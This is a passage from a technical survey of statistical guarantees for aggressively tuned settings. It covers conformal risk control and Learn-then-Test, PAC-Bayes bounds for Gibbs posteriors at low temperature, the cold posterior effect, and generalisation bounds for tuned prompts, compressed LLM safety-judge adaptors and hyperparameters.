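*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the monotonicity assumption with a form of stability. If leaving one example out of the calibration set raises the average loss on that example by at most $\beta$, the average risk is at most $\alpha + \beta$. Angelopoulos estimated $\beta$ by resampling the calibration data. For an image classifier that could decline to answer, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, $\beta$ was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above with the corrected rule. Learn-then-Test with $\delta = 0.1$ was much more cautious, and its results varied more. In a polyp-marking task with 500 calibration images, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that were wrong, $\beta$ was about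 0.00007, and the correction made no visible difference.

No one has yet proved that these resampled estimates are large enough. Angelopoulos's theorem for arbitrary bounded losses needs no estimate, but with 1,000 examples and 101 thresholds its bound on the average risk is about $\alpha + 0.075$. A user who wants an average risk of at most 0.1 therefore has to aim for a calibration risk of 0.025, whereas Learn-then-Test with Hoeffding's inequality allows 0.066. Without monotonicity or some other regularity, the proven average guarantee can be more restrictive than the high-probability one.

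In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead start from the most cautious setting and choose the most aggressive one such that it and every more cautious setting meet the target on the calibration data. The method searches in the same order as fixed-order testing but adds no margin for sampling error, and its guarantee holds on average. The guarantee relies on smooth losses and on the chosen setting changing little when one example is replaced. On medical questions, where the loss was the share of false claims among those the system kept, the method stayed closer to the target and kept more true claims than existing methods.

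### Small samples and rare selections

The extra loss in conformal risk control matters more when there are few examples. With 50 examples and $\alpha = 0.15$, the total calibration loss must be at most 6.65, or 13.3% per example. Learn-then-Test with Hoeffding's inequality and $\delta = 0.1$ cannot certify any threshold, because even with zero calibration loss the p-value is $e^{-2.25} \approx 0.105$, which is above $\delta$. The exact binomial test allows up to three mistakes out of 50.

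Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, recover part of the waste. For each possible set of $n+1$ examples, they calculate how much of the total allowance $(n+1)\alpha$ conformal risk control leaves unused, and share it among the examples. The new threshold is never less aggressive than the old one, and the average guarantee still holds. On an image-labelling task with 50 calibration examples and a 15% target, the average risk over 300 splits rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average number of labels per image fell from 10.77 to 8.92. This also widens the gap between the two kinds of guarantee, because using a more aggressive threshold can only increase the number of samples on which the true risk is above 15%.

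*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) directly compares the two guarantees for selecting cancer patients for less intensive treatment. A trial might require that at most 10% of those selected have an adverse event within three months. In simulations and on real patient records, the method with an average guarantee typically selected more patients than Learn-then-Test. Learn-then-Test was often less cautious than the classical approach, which puts a confidence band around the event rate at all thresholds at once.

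Sesia and Svetnik also prove that the two targets diverge only when the selection rule rarely selects anyone. Their average guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which counts a group with no selected patients as having no errors. If a rule selects nobody in nine groups out of ten, and every patient it selects in the tenth goes on to have an event, its false discovery rate is 10% even though all its selections are errors.

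### Thresholds in language models

Reasoning models produce long chains of text before they answer, and stopping early saves money. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) sends a question to a cheaper model without a reasoning stage if that model's uncertainty is below a threshold, which is chosen by fixed-order testing. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, this saved more than 40% of the tokens. The average loss relative to the reasoning model was 0.06 against a tolerance of 0.08, the kind of margin that a high-probability method leaves. The main version of the test relies on a normal approximation, so its confidence level is also approximate.

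*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that the risk of early stopping was not monotone in the threshold for many models and datasets, and used Learn-then-Test for that reason. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) also uses Learn-then-Test, with binomial p-values, for a system that keeps updating part of itself while it reasons. The tests treat the whole procedure, including the updates, as one setting with one risk, so they require no theory of how the updates behave.

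The freedom to choose among all the settings that pass also matters. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) considers several signals for stopping, such as the model's confidence or the number of tokens so far, and adds a rule for giving up on questions the model is unlikely to solve. According to *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), *Conformal Thinking* keeps the most efficient combination of signal and threshold that passes, and no single signal is the most efficient at every risk level.

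*CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, uses both methods. It sets its threshold for invented statements by conformal risk control. Its control of omissions has two parameters, so there is no single most aggressive value to find, and it uses Learn-then-Test instead. The guarantee on invented statements therefore holds on average, while the guarantee on omissions holds with high probability.

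## Low temperatures: when aggressive settings generalise and when they overfit

A user can detect an over-aggressive threshold by testing it on calibration questions that the model has not seen. It is harder to tell from the training data that a temperature is too low, because a low-temperature Gibbs posterior can fit that data perfectly whether or not it has learned anything. If the PAC-Bayes account is right, its bounds should be small at low temperatures that generalise and large at those that overfit.

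Papers define temperature in different ways. Every $\beta$ below is the $n/T$ of the earlier sections, so a larger $\beta$ is more aggressive.

### One draw from a Gibbs posterior

For a loss between 0 and 1, a candidate $w$ drawn from the Gibbs posterior satisfies, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the joint draws of sample and candidate,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(w)\,\|\,R(w)\big) \le \frac{\beta + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

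*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) gives the bound in this form. The bound follows from the single-draw PAC-Bayes bound, because the log-ratio there is at most $\beta$ for the Gibbs posterior when no loss exceeds 1.

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is 0.011 at $\beta = 100$. The true error is then at most 1.1% for a draw with no training errors and at most 8.9% for a draw with 5% training error. At $\beta = 100{,}000$ the right side is 10, which allows a true error of 99.995% even for a draw with no training errors.

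Bounds can be improved somewhat at high temperatures. For example, the stability argument limits the average gap to $\beta/2n$, or 0.005 at $\beta = 100$. But no bound that depends only on $n$, $\beta$ and the training error can stay useful at low temperatures if the candidates are flexible enough. Such a bound must also hold when the labels are coin flips, where every predictor has a true error of 50%.

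Suppose the prior gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the sample points. The Gibbs posterior then treats each example separately and gets it wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta/n})$. With 10,000 examples, the training error is 49.8% at $\beta = 100$, 27% at $\beta = n$ and 0.005% at $\beta = 100{,}000$. If the labels are coin flips, the true error is 50% at every $\beta$.

The risk bound in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) holds for all data distributions, so it has to become vacuous before the Gibbs posterior begins to overfit random labels. In the paper's experiments, the bound became vacuous well before the posterior reached its lowest risk on the true labels.

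### What a low temperature gains

A high temperature is safe but adds random error to the predictor. For linear regression with $d$ inputs, Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) show in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* that when $d$ is much smaller than both $\beta$ and $n$, a draw from the posterior has about $d/2\beta$ more expected loss than a predictor without the added noise. With ten inputs and $\beta = 1{,}000$ this is 0.005, which is small if the unavoidable loss is 0.5. Keeping the extra loss low requires $\beta$ to be much larger than $d$, while their generalisation bound requires $\beta$ to be much smaller than $n$. With many inputs and few examples, no $\beta$ meets both conditions.

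Their main result concerns Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise whose variance is proportional to $1/\beta$. Left to run with suitable regularisation, it settles into the Gibbs posterior, but nobody knows how long that takes for a real network. Harel and colleagues avoid the question with a version of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the KL divergence between the current distribution and the stationary one never increases. If training starts from the prior, it follows that at every moment

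$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi) \le \beta\,\big(\text{average training loss at the start} - \text{average training loss now}\big).$$

The earlier section on PAC-Bayes proved this inequality for the Gibbs posterior itself. The new version holds at any point in training and does not depend on the number of parameters.

Harel and colleagues then trained a network with four hidden layers to tell one half of the MNIST digits from the other. They used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a practical version of Langevin dynamics that takes discrete steps and uses a few examples at a time. The last column gives their 99% bound on the gap between test and training error.

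| $\beta$ | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.03n$ | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.5 points |
| $0.15n$ | 5.0% | 4.9% | 23.4 points |
| $0.4n$ | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1 points |
| $n$ | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3 points |
| $2n$ | 0.9% | 2.6% | 85.3 points |
| No added noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | above 100 points |

The test error falls with each row of the table, while the bound rises. A user who chose the temperature by minimising training error plus the bound would pick the row with the highest test error. On a similar task with pictures of clothing, the test error stayed near 6.7% from $\beta = n$ upwards, so lowering the temperature further neither helped nor hurt.

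### The share of the prior that fits

A bound can only separate MNIST from coin flips if it uses more of the data than the training error. Maurer's main theorem does this by replacing $\beta$ in the numerator of the first bound with

$$\Lambda = \min_s\left[\beta s + \ln\frac{1}{\varphi(r(w)+s)}\right],$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the share of the prior on candidates whose training error is at most $x$. Setting $s = 1$ gives back $\Lambda \le \beta$, so the new bound is never worse than the old one. Setting $s = 0$ removes $\beta$ altogether. If a share $p$ of the prior lies on the candidates with the lowest training error, then $\Lambda \le \ln(1/p)$ at every temperature, and $\Lambda$ tends to $\ln(1/p)$ as $\beta$ grows without limit.

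For a flat prior over a thousand settings, one of which fits the sample perfectly, the infinite-$\beta$ bound on the true error is $(6.9 + 8.3)/10{,}000$, or 0.15%. If fifty settings fit perfectly, it is 0.11%. The bound for a single drawn setting is tighter when others fit equally well, even if those others are never used, because a draw from a large group of good settings depends less on the details of the sample than a search that finds the only one.

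Maurer estimates that reaching a test error of about 1% on MNIST, with 10,000 examples and $\beta = 100{,}000$, would require a prior weight of about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$, on networks with a training error below 0.1%. With coin-flip labels, a fixed classifier matches all 10,000 labels with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, so the average prior weight on perfect fits is $2^{-10{,}000}$, or about $e^{-6{,}931}$. By Markov's inequality, the weight exceeds twenty times this average on at most 5% of samples. On the others, the bound for a perfect fit is at least 50%, which is the test error of any classifier on coin-flip labels.

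So the bound can distinguish the two cases even if only a tiny share of the candidates are good. But a user can't compute it. Estimating a share of $10^{-44}$ by drawing networks from the prior would take more than $10^{43}$ draws, and Maurer concedes that the bound seems incomputable.

Maurer also connects the bound to wide minima. Many researchers believe that a network generalises better if its loss stays low over a wide region around the trained weights. Critics reply that rescaling the weights can make a wide minimum narrow without changing the function the network computes. Maurer's bound measures a region's width by its prior mass, which stays the same because rescaling the weights also rescales the prior. However, the bound depends on the total prior mass of all regions with low training error, so a draw from a narrow region gets the same guarantee as one with the same training error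 from a wide region.

Maurer also shows that the share of perfect fits is positive if some classifier separates the sample with a margin and the prior has positive density everywhere. The bound is then finite at every temperature, but it may still be useless, because a large enough network can also separate randomly labelled points.

### Training error at higher temperatures

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, found a way to estimate the quantity that Maurer's first paper could not compute. The derivative of $-\ln \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-\beta r}]$ with respect to $\beta$ is the average training error $r(\pi_\beta)$ of the Gibbs posterior at $\beta$. Integrating from 0 gives

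$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi) = \int_0^\beta \big(r(\pi_\gamma) - r(\pi_\beta)\big)\,d\gamma.$$

On a plot of average training error against inverse temperature, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and its final level. The bound at a low temperature therefore depends on how quickly the training error fell at higher temperatures. For the prior that treats all labellings alike, the curve $1/(1+e^{\gamma/n})$ falls slowly and the total area is $n \ln 2$, which again gives a bound of 50%. With a prior that suits the data, the curve drops early and the area is much smaller.

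Maurer and colleagues tested this on networks trained with 8,000 examples of MNIST (digits 0–4 against 5–9) or CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles). They ran SGLD at $\beta = 0$ and at values doubling from 500 to 64,000 ($8n$), and repeated everything with random labels. A bounded version of the usual training loss determined the posterior, and the bounds are for the error rate.

The training error of a two-layer network on MNIST with true labels fell from 50% at $\beta = 0$ to 17% at $\beta = 500$ and 10% at $\beta = 1{,}000$. On CIFAR-10 it fell more slowly, and the test error was higher. With random labels, the networks reached a training error of about 10% or less at $\beta = 64{,}000$, where the bound was above 50%.

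These numbers include a correction that is not part of any theorem. SGLD only approximates the Gibbs posterior, and accounting rigorously for the error would require step sizes of around $10^{-7}$ even for the smallest network, but the experiments used 0.01 and 0.005. Maurer and colleagues therefore multiply the area by a calibration factor. They choose the smallest factor that keeps the random-label bound at or above 50% at every temperature, and apply it to the true labels too. This calibration uses only training data, but it assumes that the approximation distorts the areas for random and true labels in the same proportion.

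| Data and network | Calibration factor | Bound at $\beta = 1{,}000$ | Bound at $\beta = 64{,}000$ | Test error at $\beta = 64{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.08 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% |
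| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.18 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% |

For both datasets, the bound at $\beta = 1{,}000$ ranks the three networks in the same order as their test errors at $\beta = 64{,}000$. This is the best evidence so far that a PAC-Bayes quantity can predict which aggressive settings will work, although it comes from only six networks.

A small calibration factor deserves some suspicion. The convolutional network on MNIST fits random labels poorly, so its random-label bound reaches 50% with only a small contribution from the area. A network that could not fit random labels at all would get a factor near zero, and its calibrated bound would be little more than its training error. The bounds held in every case that Maurer and colleagues tried, but the method is least constrained where its bounds look tightest. The bounds were much looser on the full ten-digit MNIST task, where a fully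 connected network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%.

### Too little weight on the KL divergence

Low temperatures cause overfitting on some tasks. Harel and colleagues trained a network to predict the parity of three bits, chosen at random beforehand, in strings of 70 bits. The labels contained no noise. The network overfitted when $\beta$ was $n^2$ or more, and generalised better for values between about $1.5n$ and $12n$.

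With noisy labels, *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* calculates exactly how bad the damage can be. Its learning rule picks the posterior $\rho$ that minimises

$$n\,H(r(\rho)) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy in bits of a coin that comes up heads with probability $q$, and the KL divergence is also in bits. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to record which training examples the posterior gets wrong. The solution for $\lambda = 1$ is the Gibbs posterior from the PAC-Bayes section whose $\beta$ depends on its own training error $q$. For any $\lambda$,

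$$\beta = \frac{n}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1-q}{q},$$

so less weight $\lambda$ on the KL term means a larger $\beta$.

In the bad case, there is one good predictor, with a tenth of the prior weight and an error rate of $L^*$, and an infinite list of unrelated bad predictors with a higher error rate $L'$, whose prior weights decrease down the list. Suppose $L^*$ is 5%, $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$. Recording the good predictor's mistakes takes about 2,860 bits. If $L'$ is 18%, each bad predictor has a chance of about $2^{-2{,}860}$ of making no mistakes on the sample, so one of the first $2^{2{,}860}$ probably fits perfectly. Encoding it under the prior also takes about 2,860 bits. If $L'$ is slightly below 18%, a perfect fit appears earlier in the list and the rule selects it.

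The same comparison gives a worst-case limiting error of $1 - 2^{-H(L^*)/\lambda}$ for any $\lambda$ up to 1, and a more involved formula covers larger $\lambda$. The table shows the results, with $\beta$ calculated for 10,000 examples and a posterior with 5% training errors.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Worst limiting error if $L^*$ = 5% | Worst limiting error if $L^*$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 294,000 | 86% | 96% |
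| 0.5 | 59,000 | 33% | 48% |
| 1 | 29,000 | 18% | 28% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 5,900 | 6.6% | 12% |
| 100 | 290 | 5.1% | 10.1% |

For $\lambda$ of 1 or more, the predictor always stays better than chance, which the paper calls tempered overfitting. For smaller $\lambda$, it can do worse than chance if there is enough noise. The error can pass 50% once $L^*$ exceeds 11% at $\lambda = 0.5$, or 1.3% at $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the worst-case error approaches 100%, however little noise there is.

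Overfitting also makes the rule more aggressive, because a lower training error raises $\beta$. At $\lambda = 2$ and $L^*$ = 5%, the posterior's training error in the worst case is about 1.2%, so $\beta$ is about 22,000 instead of 15,000.

For the posterior to reach the error of the good predictor as the sample grows, $\lambda$ has to grow too, but more slowly than $n/\ln n$. The best choice is close to $\sqrt n$, so $\beta$ is also of order $\sqrt n$, as when one minimises the basic PAC-Bayes bound. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $n$, the posterior hardly moves from the prior and underfits.

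These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that a trained network behaves like an infinite list of unrelated predictors. But the lower bounds for $\lambda = 1$, the Bayesian case, also hold for a fully Bayesian posterior with any fixed prior on the noise level, so even the textbook Bayesian posterior can be too cold.

### Cold posteriors

Experiments with neural networks seemed to show the opposite. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks drawn from a posterior over the weights. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that the standard posterior, at $T = 1$, predicted poorly, and that lowering the temperature improved its predictions significantly. They called this the cold posterior effect.

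The posterior at temperature $T$ is proportional to $\exp(-U/T)$, where $U$ is the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the $n$ examples and the negative log of the prior. With the average log loss in place of the error rate, the standard posterior ($T = 1$) has $\beta = n$, and a cold one ($T < 1$) has $\beta = n/T > n$. Cooling also sharpens the prior, and *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) notes that cooling multiplies the variance of a normal prior by $T$. As $T$ approaches 0, the posterior concentrates at its peaks, and the Bayesian network becomes an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks.

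At first the effect looked like a problem for Bayesian theory, since the standard posterior is optimal if the model is right and the calculation is exact. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) replied that the model is never exactly right, and that a tempered posterior can express this belief better than the standard one. PAC-Bayes theory gives no reason to prefer $\beta = n$. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that some of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds contain a temperature that sets the balance between prior and data.

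Researchers have since proposed several causes, including that standard models assume noisier labels than benchmark datasets contain, since people have filtered and cleaned the images. At $\lambda = 1$, the noisy-label rule sets $\beta$ to $2.9n$ when the training error is 5% and to $6.9n$ when it is 0.1%, so cleaner data justify a colder posterior. The comparison is rough, because $\beta$ multiplies the error rate in that rule and the log loss in a Bayesian network. According to the *Primer*, modelling the label noise correctly removes part of the effect but not all of it.

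Another possible cause is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the effect in their 2021 experiments to augmentation, but Seth Nabarro and colleagues showed a year later that the effect can persist when the Bayesian model accounts for augmentation properly. Others attribute the effect to the prior, and heavy-tailed priors have reduced it in some experiments.

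*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more simply that a wrong model produces the cold posterior effect only when its standard posterior underfits. It also shows that a cold posterior is the standard posterior of a different model, with another likelihood and prior. On this view, tuning the temperature is an easy way to try other models. This agrees with the theory of noisy labels. Cooling helps a posterior that underfits and harms one that already fits noise, and the standard posterior ($T = 1$) may underfit or already fit noise.

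The most recent evidence suggests that much of the effect comes from the approximations used to sample the posterior. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximation methods and four families of priors on three image datasets, without augmentation. They lowered $T$ from 1 to $10^{-7}$, which raises $\beta$ from $n$ to $10^7 n$. The results depended heavily on the approximation method and little on the prior family.

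The effect was pronounced for methods that treat every weight as an independent normal variable. It was weaker for methods that train a set of networks and push them apart, and nearly absent when the push acts on the weights instead of the predictions. In a related 2026 paper, James Odgers and colleagues explain that the first group might need cooling because these methods can overestimate how much predictions vary across the posterior, and a lower temperature compensates. In such a case the $\beta$ in the formula differs from the one that describes the predictor, and an extreme setting may be less aggressive than it looks.

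Cheng and colleagues kept the width of each prior fixed, so their result does not show that priors are unimportant. They advise choosing the approximation method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) instead chooses the temperature by maximising a likelihood, which avoids sampling a new posterior for every value tried.

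## Tuned prompts, hyperparameters and step sizes

Tuning a temperature means choosing a single number. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about $10^{94}$ possible texts, and researchers who train an optimiser may tune thousands of settings at once. If the PAC-Bayes account is right, choices from such large sets can generalise too, as long as they take little information from the data. The KL divergence measures that information and is easy to calculate for a prompt.

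### A language model as the prior

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns both images and texts into vectors. To build an image classifier from it, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "This is a dog", and the classifier picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image's. People improve these texts by repeatedly testing them on the same labelled images, yet the classifier usually does nearly as well on new images.

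Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, explain this with a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior $P$ is a language model. Such a model gives every text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The posterior puts all its weight on the prompt $\hat\theta$ that the user keeps, so the KL divergence is the prompt's negative log-probability:

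$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{P(\hat\theta)} = -\sum_j \ln p\big(\hat\theta_j \mid \text{earlier tokens}\big).$$

If there are several classes, their costs add up. A bound of McAllester's then gives, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples,

$$R(\hat\theta) \le r(\hat\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(\hat\theta)) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

Unlike a step size, a prompt is discrete, so its complexity term is finite and this bound applies directly to the prompt the user deploys.

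Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the language model gives each a probability of about 1/20. The prompt's negative log-probability is then about 60 nats, or 3 per token. Under a uniform prior over a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 216 nats, or 10.8 per token. The table shows the penalty in each case for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Examples | Language-model prior, 60 nats | Uniform prior, 216 nats |
|---|---|---|
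| 100 | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A prompt gets the same penalty whether it was written at the first attempt or found after a million, because the bound holds for every prompt at once. Odd text gets a larger penalty than natural text, whoever wrote it.

### Prompts for image classifiers

Akinwande and colleagues wrote a greedy search to imitate an overeager prompt engineer. It extends the text for one class at a time, trying tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 and keeping the one that gives the lowest training error. They also tested prompts handwritten by other researchers. They used LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, as the prior. These results are for the larger of their two CLIP models.

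| Data and prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound, uniform prior | Bound, language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten | 4.0% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome, searched | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| Satellite images (fMoW), searched | 51.4% | 54.7% | 72.3% | 59.6% |
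| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The bounds for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet imply a prompt complexity of about 15 nats per class, compared with 108 for ten freely chosen tokens. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the total is about 15,000 nats, but this is only about 0.01 nats for each of its 1.28 million training images.

A bound like this could be small just because the search is too weak to overfit these datasets, so it is useful to test the search on noisy labels. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the searched prompts' training and test accuracy fell together. Unlike ordinary deep networks, the prompts could not memorise the wrong labels.

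The guarantee assumes that CLIP's training data did not include the images used for tuning, which nobody outside OpenAI can check because OpenAI has not disclosed the data. If the data did include them, information about those images could have reached the classifier through CLIP, and the bound's penalty for the prompt would not account for it. CLIP's developers estimated that such overlap had a small effect on their test results, but that doesn't make the bound valid. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their analysis cannot explain why CLIP has a good prompt for each task.

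With 20 images per class, searched CIFAR-10 prompts had an error bound of 63% and a test error of 13.8%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had a bound above 250% but a test error of 3.8%. Choosing the method with the lower bound would therefore have meant choosing the one with more than three times the test error.

### Prompts tuned on a few hundred examples

Most people who tune a prompt have few labelled examples. Without context about the task, a language model also gives a low probability to any question about, say, hate speech. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) therefore put a text about the task before the prompt and use the language model's probabilities given that text.

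The experiments used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments that annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. A program edited the prompt over 200 steps, with 150 to 300 examples, and in most runs it tried to minimise the bound instead of the training error. The bounds hold with 90% confidence.

| What the search minimised | Text in front of the prompt | Cost in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
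|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | Handwritten | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Bound | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
| Bound | Handwritten | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |
| Bound | Built from earlier prompts | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 70% |

The handwritten text was two short phrases saying that a prompt for hate speech detection would follow. The search that used this text produced "Is this hate speech?", while the search for the lowest training error produced a thirty-word sentence. The longer prompt fitted the sample better but did no better on new comments. The differences in test error between the rows are within the margin of error, so the experiment is better evidence about the bounds than about which prompt to use.

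The last row uses a data-dependent prior. Madras and colleagues took four prompts from an earlier search on the same task and looked for the text that made them most probable. The examples used to build such a prior cannot also be used to compute the bound. Their theorem for this prior bounds the expected absolute value of the gap, so they can use Markov's inequality to convert it into a guarantee that holds with constant probability.

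Even the best bound, 47%, is about four times the test error. A user with 200 examples could instead tune the prompt on 100 and test it on the other 100. If it got 13% of those wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an error rate of at most 24% with the same confidence. The bounds do show that a natural prompt takes little information from the data, but with so few examples even 17 nats loosens a bound considerably.

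### Judges that cost 80 bits

The same accounting works for small changes to a model's weights. A judge is a language model that checks another model's output, for instance by labelling it safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) start from an existing safety judge and fine-tune an adaptor, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the frozen model. They then compress the adaptor into as few bits as possible. If the compressed file has $|h|$ bits, the KL divergence is at most about $|h| \ln 2$, plus a small term for encoding the file's length.

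Their most compact version learns as little as one number per layer, rounds each to 2 bits and stores one shared 16-bit scale. For Llama Guard 3 8B, a judge from Meta with 32 layers, this takes $64 + 16 = 80$ bits. Recording the length brings the total to 91 bits, or 63 nats, almost the same as the 20-token prompt in the earlier example. The table gives 95% bounds for a judge from another family, Qwen3Guard 8B. The ordinary adaptors in the last column use LoRA, the standard method for this kind of fine-tuning.

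| Data | Examples | Compact adaptor, test error | Compact adaptor, bound | Ordinary adaptor, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 10.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.1% |

On the two larger datasets, the bounds are within three points of the test error, and Lamb and colleagues obtained them without holding out any data. The ordinary adaptors had lower test errors but vacuous bounds on every dataset. On BeaverTails, their files took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, too many for a non-vacuous bound even with 300,000 examples.

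A user who wants few mistakes and a guarantee might still prefer the ordinary adaptor with a held-out test. On Egida, a tenth of the data is 79 examples. If the ordinary adaptor got 9.7% of them wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an error rate of at most about 23%, compared with 36% for the compact adaptor. In Lamb and colleagues' own comparison, a held-out bound also became tighter than theirs on the two smaller datasets once they reserved about 10% of the data, and on Aegis once they reserved about 1%. When the held-out share was tiny, their bounds were tighter by up to 27 points.

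### Hyperparameters and shared benchmarks

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. People usually train a model for each setting and keep the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*, note that tuning one such penalty does not overfit the validation set, but newer methods that tune thousands or millions of hyperparameters often do.

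The PAC-Bayes penalty grows with the number of tuned hyperparameters. In the earlier step-size example, a value one prior standard deviation from the default, specified to a tenth of that deviation, added 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. At that rate, tuning twenty hyperparameters on 50,000 validation examples adds 46 nats, for a penalty of 0.02, and tuning 20,000 adds 46,000 nats, for a penalty of 0.68. Tuning that many can still work, since Cherian and colleagues cite a case in which tuning 20,000 hyperparameters of an optimiser substantially reduced the error on new images. Their own remedy for overfitting is to penalise hyperparameters for which the training and validation data pull the model's weights in different directions.

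The search also limits how much information a tuned value can contain. Suppose a researcher fixes a search rule in advance and at each step learns from the validation set only which of two settings did better. After 50 comparisons there are at most $2^{50}$ possible final settings, so the tuned value contains at most $50 \ln 2 \approx 35$ nats of information. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.043, even if each comparison depended on all the earlier ones.

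For a public benchmark, nobody can count the comparisons, because thousands of researchers have built on one another's results. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed a way around this in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, and count the bits needed to tell this expert how to reproduce a given model. Anything the expert already knew adds no bits, because it cannot depend on the test set. Any trick the field discovered later must be included in the description, since its popularity may be due to its score on the benchmark.

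If the description takes 500 bits, for example, there are at most $2^{500}$ descriptions, and the union bound gives a penalty of 0.06 on a test set of 50,000 images. Arora and Zhang showed that estimates of this kind are non-vacuous for many modern models. The length depends on how terse a description the expert could follow, so estimating it requires judgement.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested the effect of test-set reuse in 2019 by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but improvements on the old images corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones. Models that had only adapted to the old test set would not show that pattern. Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to slightly harder images rather than to reuse.

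### Steps longer than the worst case permits

Optimisation theory usually describes a class of problems by one number, $L$, the largest curvature that any of them can have. Gradient descent with step size $h$ on $\tfrac12 a x^2$, which has curvature $a$, multiplies $x$ by $1 - ha$ at every step, so it converges if $h$ is below $2/a$ and diverges if $h$ is above it. A constant step size that works for the whole class must therefore be below $2/L$, even if few of the problems have curvature near $L$.

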